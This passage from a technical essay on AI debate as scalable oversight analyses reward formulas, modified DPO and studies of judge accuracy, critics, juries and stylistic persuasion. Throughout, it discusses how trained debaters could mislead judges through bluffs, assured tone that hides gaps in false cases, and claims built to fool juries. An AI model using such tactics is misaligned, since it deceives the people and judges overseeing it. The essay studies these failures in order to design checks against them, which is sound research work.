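| Logit | log(p/(1 − p)) | −2.20 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Win or loss | 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

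Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to the probability reward, 0.10 to the log reward and 2.40 to the logit reward. An equal rise from 0.1 to 0.19 adds 0.09, 0.64 and 0.75 respectively. The log reward therefore gives the largest gains for improving weak speeches, while the logit reward gives large gains at both ends of the scale.

Near certainty, the logit can reward small increases in probability too much. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two outputs that would beat a reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. If training maximises the logit, minus a penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the starting model, it multiplies the odds of producing the second output rather than the first by ten. With the log reward, it multiplies them by only 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't reliably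 tell two such outputs apart, so much of the tenfold shift would come from noise.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. A log reward improved the model more than a logit reward did, as measured by evaluator models not used in training. If a debate judge's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, as GPT-4-Turbo's did before fine-tuning, a logit reward would magnify many small differences between them.

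The formula also determines what the opponent earns. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave one player r, the share of the judge's eight votes, and the other 1 − r. These rewards add up to 1, but the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, because subtracting one half from each reward would make them add up to 0 without changing which speech earns more.

With log rewards, the two debaters' rewards don't add up to a constant. If the judge ends at 0.5, each debater earns −0.69. If an exchange is equally likely to move the judge to 0.9 for either side, each debater would earn −1.20 on average. Both would therefore do better to avoid the exchange and leave the judge undecided, which weakens the conflict of interest that debate relies on.

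Log and logit rewards are also awkward to use with repeated votes. If all eight votes go to one debater, the opponent's vote share is 0, so its log and logit rewards are both minus infinity. An experimenter would have to cap these rewards, which isn't necessary when the reward is the vote share itself.

### Ordinary preference optimisation

Anthropic passed its rewards directly to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Arnesen and colleagues chose direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is easier to implement and tune. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and needs no reinforcement learning.

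The method starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward r(y) of an output y, minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. As Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, the best model for this goal writes y with a probability

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

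It raises the probability of high-reward outputs, but less so when β is large. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every output to a given prompt. Any model therefore implies a reward for each output. Up to the constant, it is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the output has become since training began.

To get from rewards to preferences, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a labeller prefers y₀ to y₁ is

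P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(r(y₀) − r(y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale. If π_θ is the model in training and h(y) stands for log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), the preference that the model implies is

P_θ = σ(β × (h(y₀) − h(y₁))).

The constant has cancelled out. When y₀ is the better output, ordinary DPO adjusts the model to minimise −log P_θ.

Before training, both values of h are zero and P_θ is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.5, the value Arnesen and colleagues used, and training has doubled the probability of y₀ and halved that of y₁. Then h(y₀) − h(y₁) is log 4, or 1.39, and P_θ is 0.67. The loss keeps falling as P_θ approaches 1, so DPO keeps increasing h(y₀) − h(y₁), whether the judge scored the two outputs 0.71 and 0.70 or 0.95 and 0.10, because the label records only which output scored higher.

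### Adding the judge's confidence

Arnesen and colleagues modified DPO to use the size of the difference as well. For this they needed pairs of speeches that defend the same side of the same debate, with a score for each speech. They produced them by letting two-turn debates branch:

1. A program picks one side as the target. In the first turn, the target debater writes two alternative speeches and its opponent writes one.
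2. This gives two versions of the debate, which share the opponent's speech. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent writes one.
3. The judge reads the four complete transcripts and gives the target's side a probability in each.
4. A second-turn speech receives the probability from its own transcript. A first-turn speech receives the average from the two transcripts that contain it.

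Suppose the judge gives 0.9 and 0.7 to the transcripts that follow from one opening speech, and 0.75 and 0.65 to those that follow from the other. Each opening's score is the average of its two transcripts, so the openings score 0.8 and 0.7. The score depends partly on the speeches that come after the opening, so an opening that is easy to rebut should score lower. It is a rough estimate, though, because each opening faces only one version of the opponent's second speech.

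Each branching debate yields three pairs: the two openings, and the two closing speeches in each version. Each side was the target once per question, so the 1,252 questions added 7,512 pairs in every round of training.

If the two speeches in a pair have scores C₀ and C₁, the modified method gives the pair a target preference of

P = σ(γ r₀ − γ r₁),

where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for those scores and γ is a scaling constant. Arnesen and colleagues used the probability as the reward in their main debate experiment and set γ to 7. The table compares the targets for three pairs whose scores all differ by 0.1, with γ set to 1 for the log and logit rewards to keep the arithmetic simple.

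| Scores | Probability, γ = 7 | Log, γ = 1 | Logit, γ = 1 | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1 |

With the probability reward, only the difference between the scores matters, so all three targets are the same. With the log reward it is their ratio that matters, and with the logit reward the ratio of their odds. At γ = 1, the logit target simplifies to

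P = C₀(1 − C₁) / (C₀(1 − C₁) + C₁(1 − C₀)).

If each speech won independently with the probability the judge assigned to it, this would be the chance that y₀ won, given that exactly one speech won.

The paper's example of the logit reward contains an arithmetic error. It treats a pair of scores of 0.9 and 0.1 as equivalent to a pair of 0.99 and 0.9, but the gaps are 4.39 and 2.40 logits. A correct example would be the steps from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 0.988, since each multiplies the odds by about nine.

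Training then moves the model's implied preference P_θ towards the target P by minimising

loss = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) − α π_θ(y_w),

where y_w is the higher-scoring speech. The first two terms are the cross-entropy, which is smallest when P_θ equals P. For the speeches scoring 0.8 and 0.7, it stops pushing them apart once P_θ reaches 0.67. By then the better speech has become about four times as likely relative to the other as it was in the reference model. If P is 1, the cross-entropy reduces to the ordinary DPO loss, which Sun and colleagues accordingly describe as the case of an infinite gap in reward. Their own method, which Nvidia researchers first proposed at about the same time as Arnesen's, has nearly the same loss.

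The last term, with α set to 0.005, is meant to make the better speech more likely. Cross-entropy alone doesn't ensure this, because it depends only on the difference between h(y₀) and h(y₁), which can grow while both speeches become less likely. The published formula has a plus sign before the last term, so minimising the loss would make the better speech less likely. Given the term's stated purpose, the plus sign is presumably a misprint.

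### Rewards and risk

A debater can't know in advance how the judge will react, so the choice of formula also affects whether gambles are worthwhile. For example, a bluff might get a probability of 0.95 from the judge if the opponent misses it and 0.35 if the opponent exposes it, with equal chances of each. A plainer speech would certainly get 0.64.

| Reward | Bluff, on average | Plain speech |
|---|---|---|
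| Probability | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Log | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| Logit | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Win or loss | 0.5 | 1 |

The bluff earns more than the plain speech under the probability and logit rewards, but less under the other two. The bluff is worth as much as a guaranteed score of 0.76 under the logit reward, but only 0.58 under the log reward.

The shape of each curve explains the difference. The log curve flattens as p rises, so falling from 0.64 to 0.35 lowers the reward more than rising from 0.64 to 0.95 raises it. The logit curve gets steeper above 0.5 and flattens as p rises towards 0.5, so it encourages gambling by a debater that is ahead and discourages it by one that is behind. A reward based only on winning or losing encourages the long shots that Irving and colleagues wanted to discourage. For example, if the safe speech would score 0.40 and the gamble would score either 0.55 or 0.05, only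 the gamble can win.

The log reward penalises variation in the judge's response, whatever causes it, so it does not necessarily favour honesty. A risky speech might equally be a true but difficult argument that the judge may fail to follow, and a safe one might be vague or evasive.

The order of averaging and taking the log also matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, when explaining how to fit a reward model, that maximising the expected probability differs from maximising the expected log-probability. Arnesen and colleagues average the judge's confidence over an opening's two transcripts before applying the reward formula. An opening whose transcripts score 0.95 and 0.35 therefore counts as 0.65, and the log reward ranks it above an opening that scores 0.64 on both. Taking the logs before averaging would reverse that ranking. In their set-up, the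 log reward's risk aversion could therefore affect mainly the closing speeches, which have one transcript each.

### Which reward trained the best persuaders?

To choose between the formulas, Arnesen and colleagues ran one round of training with each of the three graded rewards and one with ordinary DPO. They set γ separately for each graded reward so that the preferred speeches received the same total weight across the training set. The resulting models then debated one another and the model they all started from. The table gives the win rates of the log and logit models.

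| Reward used in training | Against the starting model | Against ordinary DPO | Against the probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Logit | 76% | 71% | 42% |

The models trained on log and logit rewards clearly outperformed ordinary DPO, so the size of the judge's preference seems to carry useful information. The model trained on the raw probability did slightly better still, so the main experiment used that reward.

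I think the narrow defeat is weak evidence, because each reward had only one round of training and the scoring may have favoured the probability reward. In the paper's tournaments, a model wins if the judge's average confidence in it, across both assignments of sides, exceeds 50%. If the comparison used the same rule, it scored models on their average raw probability, which is also what the probability reward trains them to increase.

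The more serious limitation is that win rates measure how often debaters persuade the judge, whether or not they are right. A reward that taught debaters to mislead the judge more effectively would also have raised win rates. Ranking the formulas by judge accuracy might have produced a different order.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares similar formulas on a task where the reward does depend on the truth. The models wrote their reasoning, then earned a reward based on the probability they gave to a known reference answer. Only the log reward worked well in every setting. The raw probability failed on long answers because the chance of reproducing a long text exactly is near zero, which leaves the model almost no reward to learn from. On mathematics problems with short answers, the probability-based rewards performed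 about equally well, and slightly better than rewarding only correct answers.

This is a weak argument against using raw probability in debate, because a judge choosing between two answers rarely gives either of them a probability as small as that of an exact paragraph. Also, a higher reward in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiment always meant more confidence in the reference answer, whereas half of the speeches in an assigned-side debate get a higher reward when the judge becomes more confident in a false answer.

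### How much does calibration matter?

Suppose an overconfident judge doubles every logit, so that a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.69 and 0.9 becomes 0.99. The ranking of the speeches stays the same. If each speech has one score, ordinary DPO therefore receives the same labels and best-of-N sampling keeps the same speech. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this order consistency and argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking.

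Graded rewards depend on the size of the judge's probabilities as well as their ranking. With the probability reward and γ = 7, doubling the judge's logits raises the target preference for a speech scoring 0.6 over one scoring 0.5 from 0.67 to 0.79. For a speech scoring 0.95 over one scoring 0.9, it lowers the target from 0.59 to 0.52. This kind of overconfidence therefore makes training respond more to differences between speeches in close debates and less in debates that are nearly decided.

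It can also reverse a comparison between averages. In the earlier example, the bluff's possible scores become 0.997 and 0.22, which average 0.61, while the plain speech's 0.64 becomes 0.76. The plain speech now earns more under the probability reward, although the three individual scores stay in the same order. Under the logit reward, doubling the logits doubles every reward, as doubling γ would, so the bluff still earns more on average.

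This argument holds only for distortions that apply equally to every speech. If a judge is overconfident only when a speech contains many quotations, the ranking can change.

Using ranks as rewards removes the effect of any strictly increasing rescaling. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its rank among the outputs that the starting model would write for the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. A speech that beats 90% of them gets 0.9. The paper calls this "reward calibration", but it is unrelated to whether probabilities match frequencies. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between rewards. If the judge scores every speech between 0.500 and 0.501, the ranks still cover the whole scale, and training would probably amplify noise.

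Conversely, a debater can learn slowly even when the judge ranks speeches perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, however accurate the ranking, learning is slow when the reward varies little among the outputs a model is likely to write. With other factors fixed, their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times as large.

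Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can separate one language model's outputs well and another's hardly at all. A debate judge might similarly be useful early in training but much less useful later, once nearly all the speeches for a given side get about the same score. Raising γ magnifies small differences but can't create any. If the calibrated judge always outputs 0.5, the target for every pair is σ(0), or 0.5. P_θ already starts at 0.5, so training on the cross-entropy doesn't change the model.

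Measuring calibration means scoring the judge against the truth. This is easy to confuse with using the judge to score a debater, because the formulas can look alike. A judge that gives answer A a probability of p can be scored log p if A is true and log(1 − p) if it is false. As with the fine-tuning loss described earlier, the judge's average score is then highest when p matches how often A is true. If A is true in 70% of such cases, giving it a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the average score from −0.61 to −0.76.

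Under the log reward, a debater defending A earns log p, where p is the judge's probability that A is true. The debater earns this whether A is true or false. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the reward from −0.36 to −0.11, and the reward keeps rising until p reaches 1.

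## Testing whether the judge's score favours the true answer

A debater can earn a high reward for a false answer, so training can favour honesty only if arguing for the true answer usually earns more of the judge's confidence. An experimenter who knows the correct answers can measure this before starting reinforcement learning.

### Why judge accuracy can mislead

Most debate experiments report judge accuracy, which can be high even when the judge believes whatever it is told. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge assigns that answer probability 1. On a sample of GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems), Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge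 would therefore also be right more than 90% of the time, more often than weak judges are in many debates.

OpenTrust uses no supervision. A false answer earns the same reward as a true one, so the training would not correct a model that began to lie. The judge is accurate only because the model already has the honesty that the training is supposed to produce.

Consultancy has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the judge gives the consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 when that answer is true and 0.6 when it is false. The judge sides with the consultant either way, so judge accuracy is 50% if a coin flip decides which answer the consultant argues for, and 90% if the consultant chooses for itself and picks the true answer nine times out of ten. The judge's behaviour and the consultant's incentives are the same in both cases.

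### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the incentive directly. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question. In one run, a prompt tells the agent to argue for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to that one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

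ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

In the paper's example the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the ASD is −0.22 + 0.51, or 0.29. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive ASD means that the agent gets a higher reward for arguing for the truth, and a negative ASD means that it gets a higher reward for lying. OpenTrust's ASD is log 1 − log 1, or zero.

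In one kind of debate the measure reduces to something familiar. If two copies of the same model speak simultaneously, telling the agent to switch sides only changes which copy defends which answer. The judge reads the same transcript in both runs, so p(false) = 1 − p(true) and

ASD = log(p(true) / (1 − p(true))),

which is the judge's own log-odds on the true answer. A judge that gives the true answer 0.8 then produces an ASD of 1.39. For this format the judge's own score already measures the incentive. The same formula applies to a judge that decides without hearing anyone. Rewarding an agent for agreeing with such a judge teaches it to repeat what the judge already believes.

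The ASD is the gap in reward under the log formula from the previous section, and other formulas give different gaps. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is 0.2 with the probability reward and 0.98 with the logit reward. With a win-or-loss reward, the gap is zero because the agent wins both times. A designer should therefore compute the gap with the formula used in training.

How much a gap matters depends on how hard training pushes. Take an agent that starts out equally likely to argue for either answer. If training maximises the log reward minus β times the penalty for drift, the agent ends up arguing for the true answer with probability

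e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)).

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this formula to model how an agent's choices respond to its incentives. With an ASD of 0.29, the formula gives 57% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 0.1.

This reasoning assumes that the agent can choose its answer. When sides are assigned, a positive ASD shows only that the true side starts with a higher score, and training could still close the gap.

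### A small test on arithmetic problems

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 GSM8K problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented a plausible wrong answer to each, and GPT-4o-mini judged without a calculator. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

The experiment compared debate with three alternatives. In the first, which the paper calls "Propaganda", the judge reads a single argument for one answer, roughly as a rater does in RLHF. In the second, consultancy, the judge can also question the speaker. In the third, the judge has no help and reads only the question and the two answers.

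| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

These scores use the Brier score in place of logarithms, to avoid infinite values when a probability is 0. With the published formula, the score simplifies to

2 × (p(true) − p(false)),

so it cannot exceed 2. It also converts back into the judge's average probability wherever p(false) = 1 − p(true). The unaided judge gave the true answer about 0.81 on average, and the judge of a simultaneous debate gave it 0.85 or 0.86. Debate came first, but it added only four or five points to what the judge managed alone. Neither the number of turns nor the choice between simultaneous and sequential speeches made a significant difference.

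The poor result for consultancy is more striking. The paper's explanation is that questioning the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultancy and one-sided protocols differed in their prompts as well as in the questioning, so the prompts may also have contributed. Consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct. Agents in the one-sided protocol had a milder prompt, which asked them to look for a plausible interpretation that would make their answer right.

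Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that debate's ASD tended to be higher for agents that were better at persuading the judge, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' results on persuasiveness. Each of these trends is based on five data points, one per agent.

The authors call the experiment small and demonstrative. It used models that are now old and a single judge, which could already solve most of the problems. The method also relies on prompts to make models dishonest. If a model doesn't lie as well as it could when told to, p(false) will be too low and the protocol will look safer than it is.

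### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

Elasky and colleagues studied a case closer to the intended use, in which the judge labels a stronger model's solution as correct or incorrect. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. They compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy.

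Their measure is macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For one class of answers, say the incorrect ones, let TP be the number the judge labels incorrect and rightly so, FP the number it wrongly labels incorrect, and FN the number of incorrect answers it misses. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

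The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own, with the figure for consultancy first and debate second.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
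| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three pairings substantially. The last two changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

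Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions. In the three pairings that gained, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points on incorrect solutions and by only 4 to 7 on correct ones. Debate also lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the reasoning behind it, which is worse than wasting a good example by rejecting a correct solution.

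Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better at checking solutions than at writing them, which was true in all five pairings. It must also be better at classifying solutions than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 in debate came within three points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at classifying solutions, so the judge had no extra ability to acquire from the critic.

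The judge must also treat the critic's objections as claims to check. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, for example, the judge can work through that input or just report that the critic disagrees. The gpt-oss judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, as the table shows.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule of this kind. An irrelevant measure would still rank the three pairings that gained in the top three places one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. Those three were also the most capable pairings overall, which may explain their gains instead. The researchers therefore call their explanation a hypothesis.

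Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't be used to distinguish their effects either. The first condition alone might even be enough to improve accuracy at test time. A judge that copied a much better critic without checking anything would become more accurate, and one that copied a critic no better than itself would stay about as accurate as before, as the gpt-oss judge did. Checking probably matters more in training, where an unchecked critic can be rewarded for baseless objections. Elasky and colleagues' critics had not been trained this way, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object.

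Letting the judge read only the opening statements worked as well as a full debate. Where debate helped, the two formats gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling solutions, one independent critique may therefore be enough. The experiment did not address whether rebuttals are useful during training.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in most debate experiments know little about the question. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can change the minds of judges who already hold a relevant belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. For instance, somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept a false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half of the judges started with a correct general belief and half with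 a mistaken one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements over three rounds.

Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no reliable change (51.3% to 48.8%). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance. If debate had only made everyone unsure, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, so just over half of the gain could have occurred without people learning which statement was true. With about 100 participants in each condition, the margin of error on the 57.6% figure is about ten points either way. This is decent evidence that debate weakens mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads people to the truth.

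The results for model judges were mixed. These are the accuracies of judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
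| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models already knew the facts from their training data and had little to gain. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters, and Gemma too weak to evaluate what they say. That would fit earlier findings that debate helps most when the ability gap between judge and debaters is intermediate, but the experiment did not vary the gap directly.

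In another version, system prompts gave the model judges a correct or a mistaken general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, overall accuracy hardly changed after debate, going from 52.3% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the mistaken one, so debate had pushed both groups slightly further towards what they already believed. A debater trained against such a judge would get more reward for agreeing with the judge's beliefs than for being right. Other models did better; Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the mistaken belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompts told judges both to hold the belief and to revise it for good reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model resolved conflicting instructions.

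Since the judge's confidence supplies the reward, it matters whether confident judges are right more often. People who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of judgments overall, 74.0% of those made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence, and 75.0% of those made with at least 85. Only 28% of judgments met the stricter threshold. People who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than the others, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, which would be a serious problem for a reward based on confidence.

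### Panels of judges

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for using several judges instead of one. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) provoked such errors with rhetoric alone, moving human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats such errors as a weak point of debate and looks for a protocol that would partly compensate for them.

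The case for juries depends on judges making different mistakes. If each judge is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the others, a majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 87% of the time. If the same arguments mislead all of them, a jury of any size is right 70% of the time.

Language models seem to be closer to the second case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent voters. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every panel of three that could be formed from its five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. The paper gives the variance of a panel's error as

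(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0 the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges, and at ρ = 1 extra judges make no difference.

Carro and colleagues tested juries. Among people, voting produced the largest gains in accuracy, from 43.1% to 62.5% with equal votes and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as an open question whether weighting raters by their confidence gives a better training signal, and these data tentatively suggest that it does. But individual judgments from the same conditions were already right 61.3% of the time after debate, so voting added between one and four points. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

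Panels of models gained little from debate followed by voting, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. This is partly because each debate went before two panels, one in which most judges had the correct belief and one in which most had the mistaken one. As long as the judges kept their beliefs, majority voting would be right about half the time. The test therefore shows that voting preserves an error that most of the panel shares, as Voudouris and co-authors had predicted. It is much weaker evidence about juries whose members differ in ways nobody arranged.

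Discussion mainly made model judges conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, those figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7%), even though the correct judges had been more confident.

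Discussion had a different effect on mixed panels, whose seven judges were drawn from several models and had different personas. It raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges who were wrong became more likely to give way than those who were right. This is the experiment's best support for the jury argument. However, the judges in these panels differed in both model and persona, so either could be responsible, and Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels. Their debaters also had fixed statements to defend, whereas a trained debater could search for claims that fool most of the jury. Voudouris and co-authors regard resistance to that kind of search as the crucial requirement.

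### Checks before training

A designer who has labelled questions can run five cheap checks on the set-up planned for training.

1. Run every question twice, with the agent arguing once for the true answer and once for a false one, and compare the rewards. The average is not enough. If nine questions have a gap of +1 and the tenth has a gap of −3, the average is a healthy 0.6, but on the tenth question training would reward lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases for this reason.
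2. Compare debate with the judge working alone and with several combined verdicts from the same judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, which builds on Irving and colleagues' image experiment, found that debate barely beat an ensemble of the judge over random selections of the image. If an ensemble does equally well, the opponent is adding little.
3. In a proposer-critic debate, measure whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does without it. Then read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections. Elasky and colleagues advise measuring the gap between critic and judge on the questions that will actually be used.
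4. Ask the judge for its answer before the debate, and analyse the questions it got right and wrong separately. If debate makes the judge more confident in both groups without correcting mistakes, the reward is following the judge's opinions.
5. Use enough questions. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is four points, as large as many of the differences in this section. Halving it takes 400.

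These checks, like the reliability diagram, need to be repeated during training. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth during training, even with a critic present.

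## Testing how far style sways the judge

The checks in the previous section show whether the true answer earns the higher reward, but not which features of a speech the judge responds to. If training makes a debater more persuasive, its speeches may contain better evidence or may only sound better, and a controlled test can distinguish the two cases.

### Evidence and style

Some features of a speech give the judge a reason to believe it. A verified quotation shows what the story contains, and a calculation written out in steps lets the judge repeat each one. A speech for either answer can be long, emphatic or confident in tone, and can come first or last, so these features alone are not evidence.

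Style and substance are hard to separate. A longer speech may contain more evidence, and an assured tone would be informative if debaters sounded sure only when they had good grounds. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) gives reason to doubt that they do. Ten models held 60 policy debates and privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. The average estimate rose from 73% to 83% over three rounds, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended at 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates still rose to 57%. These estimates were private, but if the tone of a speech reflects them, both debaters will usually sound sure of winning.

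Khan and colleagues compared speeches containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the debater defending the false answer more than its opponent. Arguments contain reasoning as well as style, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, but it suggests that the two sides may not benefit equally from eloquence.

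### A controlled test

To measure the effect of style, an experimenter changes only the style of one speech in a debate and records how much the judge's probability shifts.

In a constructed example, the judge reads two plain speeches and gives the false answer a probability of 0.45 and the true answer 0.55. The experimenter rewrites the speech for the false answer in an assured tone, keeping every claim and quotation and roughly the same length. The judge now gives the false answer 0.60, so the change in tone has reversed the verdict. The shift is 0.15, or 0.61 on the logit scale. With the probability reward and γ = 7, the target preference for the assured speech over the plain one is σ(7 × 0.15), or 0.74, so training would make the assured tone more common.

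Next, the experimenter rewrites the speech for the true answer in the same way. The table shows the judge's probability for the true answer in two possible outcomes, assuming the two shifts add on the logit scale.

| Speeches | Tone helps both sides equally | Tone helps the false side more |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Only the false side assured | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only the true side assured | 0.69 | 0.58 |
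| Both assured | 0.55 | 0.43 |

If an assured tone helps both sides equally, its effects cancel once both debaters have learned it. Until then it adds noise, because one speech may get a higher reward than another for its tone rather than its evidence. If the tone helps the false side more, the debater with the false answer gets the higher reward. This could happen if the tone hides gaps in a case, since a false case usually has more of them.

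The test needs two controls. Judges sometimes change their verdict when they read the same transcript again, so the experimenter has to subtract the changes that happen by chance. The experimenter should also make a change that ought to matter, such as deleting the decisive quotation, because a judge that is only guessing can look as if it resists style. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal arguments. The smallest models seemed hard to persuade when they were given both sides, but were the easiest to persuade when they were given only one. The paper suggests that they were poor at telling competing arguments apart and so behaved more randomly.

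### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

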